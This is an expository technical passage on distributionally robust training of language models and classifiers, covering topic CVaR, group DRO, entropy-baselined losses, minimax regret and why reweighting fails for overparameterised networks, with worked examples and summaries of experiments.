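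*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses a lemma showing that when subpopulations depend only on chosen attributes, the worst case is the CVaR of the mean loss given those attributes. For topics, this is easy to compute by replacing each sentence's loss with the mean loss of its topic and then computing CVaR as before.

### A worked example

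Suppose the training data has three topics. Business makes up 20% of the sentences and has a mean loss of 40 per sentence, sport makes up 70% with a mean loss of 30, and law makes up 10% with a mean loss of 60. The average loss over all sentences is 0.2 × 40 + 0.7 × 30 + 0.1 × 60 = 35.

Oren and colleagues find the worst mixture by filling the worst topics first. They sort the topics by loss, give the worst one as much weight as the limit p_train(z)/α allows, then move on to the next, and stop when the weights add up to 1. This must be optimal, because moving weight from a topic with a higher loss to one with a lower loss can only reduce the average. At α = 0.2, law can have at most 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Business could have up to 1, but only 0.5 is left, so it takes that and sport gets nothing. The worst case is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50. (Oren and colleagues print the shares as 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1,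 which add up to 1.1. Changing 0.8 to 0.7 leaves the weights as they were.)

The example-level worst case depends on how much losses vary within a topic. Suppose half of each topic's sentences have a loss 20 above the topic mean and half have a loss 20 below it. The hardest fifth of the data then consists of the hard half of law (5% of the data, loss 80), the hard half of business (10%, loss 60) and another 5% from the hard half of sport (loss 50). The average loss over this fifth is 62.5.

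The difference between 50 and 62.5 comes from variation within topics. The hardest fifth is one quarter law, one half business and one quarter sport. Sentences drawn at random from those topics in the same proportions would have an average loss of 42.5, and picking the hard sentences from each topic raises it by 20, to 62.5. If sentences differed from their topic mean by 5 instead of 20, the example-level worst case would be 52.5, and if they did not differ at all, both methods would give 50.

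The level α affects the two worst cases differently:

| Level α | Weights on business, sport and law | Worst mixture of topics | Worst subset of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 0, 0, 1 | 60 | 80 |

Once α falls to the smallest topic's share of the data, lowering it further does not change the topic worst case, but the example-level worst case keeps rising towards the loss of the single hardest sentence.

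### From one group to one group per example

With a single group, the adversary has no proportions to change, so DRO reduces to average-loss training. With one group per example, every reweighting of examples is a mixture of groups, so DRO becomes example-level robustness. Li, Namkoong and Xia similarly describe the choice of attributes as a scale from simple groups defined by one variable to the most conservative case, in which the attributes include the whole input and its answer.

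Splitting groups can only enlarge the robustness set, since any mixture of the original groups is also a mixture of their parts. At α = 0.2 the example gives these worst cases:

| Groups | Worst case |
|---|---|
| All the data together | 35 |
| Sport; business and law merged | 46.7 |
| Business, sport, law | 50 |
| The easy and hard halves of each topic | 62.5 |

Six groups are enough to reach the example-level value here because all the losses within each half are equal. If each topic were instead split in two at random, there would still be six groups, but the worst case would stay at 50 because both halves of a topic would have the same mean. The number of groups matters less than whether the boundaries separate easy examples from hard ones. Grouping the sentences into bands by loss would bring back the problem that topics were supposed to solve.

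### The spread of losses between groups

Hu and colleagues derived a formula that shows what their version of the method penalises. Let R be the average loss, R_z the loss on group z, and δ the radius of the divergence ball. Then

worst-case loss = R + √δ · √( Σ_z p(z)(R_z − R)² ).

The second square root is the standard deviation of the group losses, weighted by group size. A model therefore scores well if its average loss is low and its losses are similar across groups.

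The formula holds for the Pearson divergence, which is the average of (w(z) − 1)² over the groups, where w(z) is the factor by which the adversary multiplies group z's share. The factors average 1, so the adversary adds Σ_z p(z)(w(z) − 1)(R_z − R) to the ordinary loss. For a fixed divergence δ, this sum is largest when w(z) − 1 is proportional to R_z − R, and it then equals √δ times the standard deviation of R_z.

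Hu and colleagues also require δ to be fairly small, because otherwise a group much easier than the average could get a negative factor, which would be meaningless as a proportion. The formula could then reward a model for doing worse on its easiest group, since that would bring the group losses closer together.

In the three-topic example, the group losses have a variance of 85 and a standard deviation of about 9.2, and the condition holds for δ up to 3.4. At δ = 0.5, the value in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the worst-case loss is about 41.5. The adversary reaches this loss by raising the weight on law from 10% to 29% and on business from 20% to 28%, while lowering the weight on sport from 70% to 43%.

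Treating each example as its own group adds the within-topic variance of 400 to the between-topic variance of 85. The standard deviation rises to about 22 and the worst-case loss at δ = 0.5 to about 50.6. In this example, more than four fifths of the variance that example-level robustness penalises is within-topic variance, which the topic set excludes.

With groups, worst-case error also no longer has to rank classifiers by their average error. Take two of the invented classifiers from the previous section, one wrong 10% of the time on each of five equally common topics, and the other wrong 45% of the time on one topic and never on the rest. The second has a slightly lower average error, 9% compared with 10%, but with δ = 0.5 the group formula gives about 22% for the second and 10% for the first.

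### What the guarantee covers

The topic set covers new mixtures of known topics, as long as no topic becomes more than 1/α times as common as it was in training. In the example, law can make up at most half of the test data at α = 0.2, and no mixture within that limit has a loss above 50. The guarantee does not cover three other kinds of change.

Text within a topic can change, and the topic guarantee does not rule out a test set that looks like the hardest fifth of the sentences in the example, which has a loss of 62.5. Duchi and colleagues warn that assuming a fixed distribution within groups may be too optimistic when something unmeasured differs between them. In predicting whether someone will reoffend, for instance, the relationship between the type of crime and the outcome may depend on income or location, which the data does not record. They propose a further worst case over such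 hidden factors. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also addresses uncertainty over the distribution inside each group. Both approaches give the adversary some freedom to change the distribution within groups.

Test data can include topics that were absent from training. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes group DRO as interpolation, because group DRO's guarantee applies to targets that are mixtures of the source distributions. Invariant learning tries to extrapolate by learning a representation whose relationship to the label is unaffected by the changes seen between sources. Oren and colleagues did obtain better results on TripAdvisor hotel reviews after training on restaurant reviews and news. Hotel reviews resemble restaurant reviews but are not a mixture of the training topics, so the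 gain is an empirical finding that the guarantee does not imply.

Finally, a group can span several topics. Suppose half the business text and half the sport text is in slang, and in both topics a model has a loss of 6 on slang and 2 on standard prose. The average loss is 4 on each topic, and so also on every mixture of them. The adversary cannot raise the loss by changing the mixture, although the model does badly on half the data.

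Fairness research calls this problem "fairness gerrymandering". *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains that a classifier can look fair on every group in a fixed list and still treat structured subgroups, such as combinations of those groups, very unfairly. Li, Namkoong and Xia give an example using the best available model for predicting a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The model's error varied considerably between combinations of age and race, but breakdowns by age alone and by race alone did not show this.

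Adding more groups to the list helps only if someone thinks of the right ones. Searching for them automatically is also difficult. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves that finding a subgroup that a model treats unfairly is computationally equivalent to a standard learning problem, which is hard in the worst case, although ordinary machine-learning heuristics often work. Li, Namkoong and Xia avoid the list by considering every large enough subpopulation that the chosen attributes can define. But they use this approach to evaluate finished models, and they note that training on such an objective scales poorly to deep networks.

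### Whether topics shift as units

The case for topics depends on the empirical claim that topic proportions change more readily than the text within each topic. Hu and colleagues argue that data collected in the same situation will probably "share the same destiny" when the distribution shifts. Their examples of situations are times and places, so extending the argument to topics requires a further assumption.

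In some applications, it is obvious how the group proportions could change. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which medical tests they had, so the size of each group depends on how often doctors order that combination of tests, which can change with clinical practice. For text, the proportions would change if people began using a model for different purposes, and there is good evidence that they do. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the share of messages seeking information grew from 14% to 24%, while the share for writing fell from 36% to 24%. Anthropic (2026) found that use of Claude.ai became more varied between November 2025 and February 2026, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24% to 19% of traffic, as The Decoder reported.

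These categories are closer to tasks than to subjects, and the shifts are mild. An α of 0.58 would cover the growth in information seeking, whereas α = 0.2 allows fivefold increases. But the figures are averages over all users of a service. A company that uses a language model only for restaurant reviews has a far more extreme mixture, the kind of case Oren and colleagues had in mind.

The other half of the claim, that text within a topic stays the same, is less well supported. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examines three large collections of web text, the longest of which covers 2013 to 2025. The mix of domains moved steadily away from that of 2013, as the topic account predicts, but so did the distribution of parts of speech and the average document embedding, a numerical representation of meaning. Documents also became longer. Some of the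 drift reflects how the text was gathered, since the sharpest changes came in 2017, when the web crawl behind all three collections expanded its coverage.

Thomas and colleagues also trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection. They measured how much higher each model's loss was on another year's text than the loss of the model trained on that year. This excess loss grew with the distance between the years, and it was larger when a model trained on older text was tested on newer text than the other way round. The experiment does not show how much of the excess comes from changing domain proportions and how much from changes within domains.

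Other studies measure change within topics. *Mind the Gap* (2021) sorted documents into topics with an automatic topic model and measured a language model's perplexity on each topic as the test text became more recent. Performance changed faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. If the text within topics had stayed the same, performance on all three should have been stable. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for models that are updated over time, gives similar evidence. Web text from before February 2016 was the most valuable for questions about mathematics, while for the programming site Stack Overflow, using less old data helped.

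Writing style is the clearest example of a change that cuts across topics. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analysed 638,937 preprint records from artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. They compared trends in the abstracts before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In all four fields, words became longer relative to the earlier trend and the most deeply nested sentence structures became shallower. When they divided each field into at most ten topics, the largest changes were in topics related to deep learning and language models, but other topics changed in similar ways. Because the style changed in most topics at once, no mixture of pre-2022 topics would reproduce it.

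Hubarava and Ineichen caution that their analysis does not fully separate changes within topics from changes in topic proportions. A topic from an automatic clustering is a mixture of narrower subjects, and a shift among those looks like a change within the topic. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) concludes that separating change over time from change of domain is "hardly possible", since even a single source may cover different domains at different times. With finer topics, some of the apparent change within topics would become a change in proportions, but the robustness set would move closer to the example-level one.

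Grouping by date, as Hu and colleagues suggest, would capture changes in style that topics miss, but only changes among past years. Next year's text is a new group and may not resemble any mixture of earlier years.

The topic guarantee can still be useful when its assumption is only roughly true. If changes within topics raise the mean loss on each topic by at most ε, the loss on any allowed mixture also rises by at most ε. In the three-topic example, an increase of up to 3 on each topic would raise the bound from 50 to 53. This increase may be small for slow-moving subjects, but for politics or sport it could outweigh the benefit of choosing the right mixture. Newer training text would then help a model more than different topic weights.

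## Training against the worst mixture of topics

The worst mixtures calculated so far used plain log losses. A topic can have a high log loss because the model has learned it badly, or because its sentences would be hard for any model to predict. More training helps only in the first case, so topic CVaR subtracts an estimate of each topic's difficulty before finding the worst mixture.

### Unpredictable topics dominate the raw loss

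The log loss of a sentence is the sum of the losses on its words. A long news sentence therefore has a higher loss than a short remark about a restaurant, even for a model that predicts both as well as possible. When Oren and colleagues applied CVaR to the raw log loss of topics, training concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories.

An idealised example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that no sentence could belong to both news and reviews, and that the model can represent any distribution over sentences. It can then learn both topics perfectly, and the only remaining choice is the share w of its probability that goes to news. Let H(news) be the entropy of news, which is the lowest mean loss that any model of news can reach. The model's mean loss is H(news) − log w on news and H(reviews) − log(1 − w) on reviews. If the adversary may choose any mixture,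 the best defence is to make the two losses equal, which gives

w/(1 − w) = exp(H(news) − H(reviews)).

If the entropy of a news sentence is 10 nats higher than that of a review sentence, robust training on raw losses sets the odds at about 22,000 to 1 in favour of news, and the loss on reviews is 10 nats higher than for a perfect model of reviews alone. Average-loss training on a mixture with 10% reviews would set 1 − w to 0.1, making the loss on reviews only 2.3 nats higher than for that perfect model. So robust training on raw losses can harm the rare topic more than average-loss training does.

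### Measuring loss against the best possible model

Oren and colleagues therefore replace the log loss with a baselined loss,

ℓ(x, z; θ) = log p(x | z) − log p_θ(x),

where p(x | z) is the probability of sentence x under its topic's own distribution and p_θ(x) is its probability under the model. Within topic z, the expected value of −log p_θ(x) is the ordinary mean loss L(z; θ), and the expected value of log p(x | z) is minus the topic's entropy, −H(z). The expected baselined loss is therefore

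L(z; θ) − H(z) = KL(p(x | z) ‖ p_θ),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the topic's distribution and the model. It is zero if the model reproduces the topic exactly and positive otherwise. The full topic CVaR objective is

min over θ of sup over p(z) in the topic robustness set of Σ_z p(z) KL(p(x | z) ‖ p_θ).

In the example with news and reviews, the entropies no longer affect the result. The best w is one half, and the loss on each topic is log 2 (about 0.69) above its minimum.

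Average-loss training does not need this correction. Its topic proportions are fixed, so the entropies add the same constant to every model's average loss. In DRO the adversary chooses the proportions, and it can raise the objective simply by picking topics with a high entropy. (Later methods for choosing the training data of large language models use a similar difference under the name "excess loss".)

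Nobody knows the true entropy of a topic, so it has to be estimated. Oren and colleagues fitted a separate bigram model to each topic, which predicts every word from the one before it, and used that model's mean loss in place of H(z). Bigram models predict text poorly, so this loss is well above the entropy. If the error is the same for every topic, the worst mixture stays the same, because the adversary's weights add up to 1 and an error of c in every baseline therefore changes the loss of every mixture by c.

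Errors that differ between topics do matter. The table takes the three topics from the previous section and adds invented entropies and bigram losses:

| Topic | Model's loss | Lowest possible loss | True baselined loss | Bigram model's loss | Estimated baselined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 40 | 25 | 15 | 45 | −5 |
| Sport | 30 | 26 | 4 | 34 | −4 |
| Law | 60 | 58 | 2 | 66 | −6 |

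On raw losses at α = 0.2, the worst mixture was half law and half business. But the model's loss on law is already almost as low as it can be, and business has the most room for improvement. With the true baseline, the adversary puts all its weight on business, which is allowed because business makes up 20% of the data. The bigram model's loss, used as the estimated baseline, is 8 too high on sport and law but 20 too high on business. This makes sport look worst, so training would concentrate on it. Because a bigram model ignores everything before the previous word, it is likely to underestimate the room for improvement on topics whose sentences depend on longer context.

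### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) studied this kind of correction in general form in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. A model's regret on a distribution is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss any model in the same class achieves on that distribution. Minimax regret optimisation picks the model whose largest regret over the robustness set is smallest.

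In their example, a learner has to estimate the mean of a distribution under squared loss and may answer only 0.3 or 0.6. One possible distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Answer | Loss on the constant | Loss on the coin | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

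DRO picks 0.6, while minimax regret picks 0.3. Compared with 0.3, picking 0.6 lowers the loss on the coin by 0.03 but raises the loss on the constant by 0.21. Most of the loss on the coin is noise, since even the correct answer of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25.

Regret and the entropy-baselined loss are equal on a topic if some model in the class can reproduce that topic exactly. They differ when the models are too small to do so. The baselined loss on that topic then stays high however long training continues, and the adversary keeps choosing it. Regret avoids this by comparing the model only with others in its class, but it requires training a reference model for each topic.

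Minimizing regret also works well only if the reference models are sensible. Agarwal and Zhang give a counterexample with three models and two groups. Model X has losses of 0 and 1 on the two groups, model Y has 0.5 and 0.9, and model Z has 0.51 and 0.4 (the 0.51 stands for anything slightly above 0.5). Most people would choose Z, and so does DRO. Minimax regret chooses Y, because X sets the reference loss for the first group at 0, even though X is useless on the second, and this makes Z's largest regret 0.51 and Y's 0.5. They suggest this can happen in practice when the lowest losses come from overfitting.

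Their main theorem bounds the largest regret, over the distributions in the set, of a model learned from n examples. If no distribution in the set makes an example more than B times as likely as in training, this regret exceeds the lowest attainable value by at most order B/√n. For topic mixtures B is 1/α, so at α = 0.2 the same margin requires about 25 times as many examples as it would without any shift. The lowest attainable value may itself be high if no single model does well on every topic.

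### The topic CVaR algorithm

The dual form of CVaR, which works well for single examples, is awkward for topics. It would compare each topic's exact mean loss with the threshold η, but training on small batches gives only noisy estimates of that mean. Suppose a topic's true mean loss equals η, so that its excess is zero. If the estimates are 5 too high half the time and 5 too low the other half, the average estimated excess is 2.5. Oren and colleagues therefore treat training as a game in which the adversary and the model take turns. A topic model assigns every sentence to a topic before training, and each round then has four steps:

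1. Draw a training sentence x and look up its topic z.
2. Update the running estimate of the topic's share of the data and the running mean of its baselined loss.
3. Choose the mixture p(z) with the highest running loss, by filling the worst topics first.
4. Take a gradient step on the sentence, scaled by how much the mixture raises or lowers its topic:

θ ← θ − ε · [p(z)/p_train(z)] · ∇ℓ(x, z; θ),

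where ε is the learning rate. The baseline does not depend on θ, so it affects the choice of mixture in step 3 but not the direction of the gradient. In the experiments each step used a batch of 500 sentences.

With the true baselined losses from the table, business gets a weight of 1 at α = 0.2. The ratio p(z)/p_train(z) is then 5 for business and 0 for sport and law. The algorithm therefore gives no weight to most of the data and takes large steps on the rest, as CVaR training on single examples does.

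This can make training unstable, and Oren and colleagues made three changes to prevent it. They never trained with α below 0.2, even when the test topic made up only a tenth of the data. They set a minimum of 0.1 on the ratio, so every sentence counts at least a tenth as much as usual. They also replaced the plain running means with exponentially weighted moving averages, which gradually give less weight to losses from early in training, when the model was bad at everything. With these changes, they report, training reliably converged to similar validation losses.

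Both changes are sensible compromises, but they also make the method tested in the experiments milder than the one the formula describes. With α at 0.2, the formal guarantee no longer covers a test set drawn entirely from a topic that makes up a tenth of the data. The minimum ratio adds a little average-loss training to the worst-case objective. In the example, sport and law make up 80% of the data, so a ratio of 0.1 gives them a combined weight of 0.08, compared with a weight of 1 on business.

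### The group DRO update

Step 3 can move all the weight from one topic to another between rounds if their running losses are close. Sagawa and colleagues saw the algorithm become unstable in some settings, and it came without a proof of convergence. They changed the weights gradually instead. Their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, starting with equal weights, multiplies it by an exponential of the group's current loss L_g, and rescales the weights to add up to 1:

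q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η L_h).

Here η is a step size, not the threshold from CVaR. A gradient step then updates the model, with each group's loss counted in proportion to its weight.

With losses of 15, 4 and 2 for business, sport and law, equal starting weights and η = 0.01, the multipliers are e^0.15 = 1.162, e^0.04 = 1.041 and e^0.02 = 1.020. The new weights are about 36%, 32% and 32%. If the losses stayed the same for 20 steps, the weights would reach 84%, 9% and 6%. In real training, the loss on business would fall as its weight rose, and the weights would settle once no group was clearly worse than the others. As in topic CVaR, adding the same constant to every loss makes no difference, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor. Unlike topic CVaR, this update has no limit set by α and does not subtract a baseline.

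For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The error bound also grows with the number of groups m, so the number of steps needed to guarantee a given error grows at least as fast as m². This is one reason to prefer fewer groups, though the proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Robust training took less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes over the data.

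### When every group's training loss reaches zero

Both algorithms can fail with large networks. A classifier with enough parameters can fit every training example, and its training loss is then close to zero on every group. This minimises both the average and the worst-group training loss, whatever the group weights. The classifier's errors appear only on new data, where they can still be much more frequent in some groups than in others.

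Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds (photographs of waterbirds and landbirds), CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so the hardest cases are sentences that contain such a word but follow from the other sentence. These are 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

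Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to convergence with standard settings, and then tried two ways of stopping them from fitting the training data perfectly. One was a much stronger ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. They raised the multiple from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, which meant one pass over the photographs instead of 300 (Waterbirds) or 50 (CelebA), and three passes over MultiNLI instead of 20. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, in per cent, on training data and then on test data:

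| Regularisation | Dataset | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 / 60.0 | 100.0 / 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 / 65.7 | 99.0 / 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 / 21.3 | 97.5 / 84.6 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 / 37.8 | 93.4 / 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 / 6.7 | 74.2 / 86.0 |
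| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, but it gained 17 points on Waterbirds, even though both networks fitted the training data perfectly. The zero-loss argument does not explain this gain, which also conflicts with the general statement by Sagawa and colleagues that group DRO brings no improvement under these conditions.

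With stronger regularisation, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of between 78% and 88%. The same change lowered the worst-group accuracy of average-loss training on both photograph datasets, because a network that can no longer fit all the training data loses accuracy on the smallest groups first. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.8 points below that of average-loss training. A stronger ℓ2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

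Even a regularised network can fit small groups better in training than in testing. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's number of training examples and C is a constant to tune. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 photographs and 0.04 for a group of 3,000. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point. The baselined loss also shifts each group's loss by an amount that does not depend on the model, but it subtracts the loss that no model could avoid, whereas this adjustment adds the extra loss that will probably appear on new data.

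A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often during training. After tuning, this reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for average-loss training and 77.7% for group DRO. Equal sampling fixes the weights by group size, but a small group isn't necessarily a hard one. For convex losses, some fixed weights would give the same model as DRO, but finding them takes as much work as solving the DRO problem.

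### Why the weights can stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains the failure of unregularised training mathematically. Its results cover any method that minimises a weighted loss over the training examples, including methods that change the weights at every step, such as group DRO.

The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step moves the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs. Reweighting the examples changes the coefficients, but the step stays in the span of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one reachable point fits all the data, so any weighting that brings the training error to zero ends at that point.

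Suppose a model with three parameters starts at zero and trains on two examples, the input (1, 0, 0) with target 1 and the input (0, 1, 1) with target 2. Every step adds multiples of these two inputs, so the parameters always have the form (a, b, b). Fitting both targets requires a = 1 and b = 1. The parameters (1, 2, 0) would also fit, but training cannot reach them. Giving the second example a hundred times as much weight makes b reach 1 sooner but doesn't change the final model.

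Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also proved that for wide neural networks with squared loss, the difference between reweighted and ordinary training disappears as the width grows, provided each example's weight converges to a positive value. The result is similar for linear classifiers trained with logistic loss. Their loss never reaches zero and their parameters grow without limit, but the direction of the parameters approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin, which does not depend on the example weights.

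An ℓ2 penalty changes this only if it is strong. If a wide network's training loss still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε. In the digit example, all three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1. A penalty of 10 led them to different parameters but also kept the training loss above zero. This agrees with the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, in which group DRO helped most when the networks no longer fitted the training data perfectly.

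The theorems assume linear or extremely wide networks and unlimited training time, so they have little bearing on early stopping. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping works on some easy tasks, but they cite benchmarks of real applications where robust methods still brought no significant improvement, and conclude that reweighting is not enough. Their suggestions include more training data, a better starting point from pretraining, and losses that enforce a larger margin on small groups. The benchmark results are probably compatible with the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, because those two datasets each contain a known misleading cue and have groups that isolate exactly that cue. Most applications lack such groups.

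Language models are less prone to this problem. The same words can have many continuations, so a model can reach zero loss only by memorising the text, and topics continue to compete for its capacity. Sagawa and colleagues make the same distinction between their classifiers and earlier work on language modelling. The problem returns when a large model is trained for many passes over a small dataset, as often happens in fine-tuning.

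### Restraining the group weights

Recent work has concentrated on a different weakness, the tendency of the weights to collapse onto one group. A common remedy is a penalty on weights that are far from equal. The adversary then maximises

Σ_g q_g L_g − λ KL(q ‖ u),

where u gives every group the same weight. The solution is q_g proportional to exp(L_g/λ). With losses of 15, 4 and 2, λ = 10 gives weights of 62%, 21% and 17%, while λ = 1 puts practically everything on the worst group. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) introduces a term of this kind specifically to prevent collapse.

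In *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a speech model on about 8,100 hours of audio in five languages, using four random codebooks. Each codebook turns the same audio into a different prediction task, and these tasks were the groups. At one point in training without a penalty, a codebook with a loss of 3.35 had all the weight, although the other losses were between 3.29 and 3.31. With the penalty, losses between 3.41 and 3.58 led to weights between 23% and 28%, as the formula predicts for λ = 1.

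After fine-tuning for speech recognition, the average share of wrong words across the five languages was as follows:

| Weights on the four codebooks | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Equal | 8.9% |
| Worst case, λ = 0 | 9.1% |
| Worst case, λ = 0.5 | 8.6% |
| Worst case, λ = 1.0 | 8.4% |
| Worst case, λ = 1.5 | 8.6% |

Training on the pure worst case did slightly worse than using equal weights, and all three penalised versions did better. Since the groups are tasks and not parts of the data, the result is evidence about how to optimise the weights but not direct evidence about subpopulation shift.

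Near-ties between groups are also a problem in theory. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, studied a version of group DRO that uses unlabelled target data. They found that the adversary's problem becomes unstable when the groups are very similar, because the data then hardly determine which one is worst. Ordinary confidence intervals can fail then, or when a single group takes nearly all the weight. Splitting a topic into several nearly identical clusters could cause the same instability.

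Results on medical scans are harder to interpret. In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) detected COVID-19 in scans from four hospitals and scored their models by F1, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. Group DRO scored 0.817 without a penalty and 0.835 with a penalty of 0.5. In a second task, with eight groups defined by sex and diagnosis, it scored 0.804 without a penalty, then 0.759, 0.787, 0.815 and 0.787 as the penalty rose. One of those groups had only five training scans, so some of this variation may be noise. Also, under the published equations, changing the penalty's strength should have had no effect, because the penalty depends only on the group weights and the rule that updates those weights leaves it out.

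The best recent evidence on fine-tuning language models comes from Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*. They trained models to label what patients and clinicians do in secure messages, such as giving information or sharing a decision. The training set had only 448 messages. The nine categories served as groups and ranged from 26 to 930 annotations. On the three smallest of the four Llama models, standard group DRO lowered the F1 score for categories by an average of 1.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

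To restrain the weights, STaR-DRO tracks each group's loss with a moving average, gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult, limits that extra weight, and never reduces any group below its normal weight. This version raised F1 on all four models. The average gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 1.1 points across both levels of labels, which is modest for such a complicated method. The average loss per group on validation data fell by 21%. The moving average and the lower limit on weights resemble changes that Oren and colleagues made seven years earlier, which suggests that they are useful beyond this one experiment.

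### Uncertainty within the groups

Everything so far assumes that the training examples represent their group well. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* drops this assumption. In addition to the worst mixture of groups, it considers the worst distribution for each group within a Wasserstein ball around that group's training data. In each round, the algorithm alters every training example to raise its loss, minus a penalty for the distance moved. It then computes the group losses on the altered examples, updates the group weights by the exponential rule, and takes a gradient step on the model.

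The main experiment predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, with six groups defined by race and income. The training data contained all levels of education equally often and the test data had the natural distribution, so the make-up of each group changed. The table gives means over ten runs:

| Training method | Average accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
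| Average loss | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| Wasserstein DRO without groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Group DRO with uncertainty within groups | 71.5% | 61.3% |

Groups account for most of the improvement. Protecting against altered examples without groups did worse than average-loss training, while adding that protection to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by another five points. The standard deviations for the two group-based methods were 3.9 and 6.1 points, so their results overlap. The gap was wider when the share of highly educated people in the test data varied from 90% to 10%, with worst-group accuracy of 60% to 63% for the new method and roughly 40% to 45% for group DRO.

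The extra protection takes a lot of computation, since the algorithm took 100 additional gradient steps per example in every round. It also relies on making small changes to numerical features. Words cannot be changed by small amounts, so a version for text would have to alter the numerical representations of words or sentences, and the altered representations might not correspond to anything a person would write.

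## Tests of topic-based robustness on text and other data

The main evidence for topic CVaR is the 2019 experiment in which adding news text raised an ordinary language model's perplexity on Yelp reviews from 32 to 43. With topic CVaR, perplexity rose about half as much. Other researchers have since tried topics and clusters on different tasks, with much weaker results.

### Reviews diluted with news

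Oren and colleagues put the same 500,000 Yelp sentences in every training set. They then added newswire sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark until reviews made up a chosen fraction α* of the total, which takes 500,000(1 − α*)/α* news sentences. Every model trained on 30,000 batches of 500 sentences, or 15 million sentences in all, so more news meant fewer passes over the reviews:

| Share of reviews, α* | News sentences added | Passes over the reviews |
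|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.7 | about 214,000 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 750,000 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 4,500,000 | 3 |

The paper equates the 30,000 batches with 100 passes over the Yelp corpus, which does not fit its other numbers. The test set contained only new Yelp sentences. The training reviews were the same at every α*, so a model unharmed by the added news would score the same each time.

The models were Transformers trained from scratch on single sentences. They shared a vocabulary built from the 10,000 most frequent words of each corpus, so their perplexities are comparable. Oren and colleagues formed the groups with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which finds sets of words that tend to occur together. They chose ten topics because this gave stable clusters of similar sentences. They did not give LDA the corpus labels. For comparison, they trained an "oracle", which was topic CVaR with the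 two true corpus labels as its topics.

With no news added, topic CVaR and average-loss training did equally well. At α* = 0.7, the extra news helped slightly. Below α* = 0.4, the average-loss model's perplexity rose steeply, and stopping its training at the best point for Yelp validation data hardly helped. At α* = 0.1, topic CVaR lowered perplexity from 43 to about 37.5, which raised the typical probability of the correct word by about 15%.

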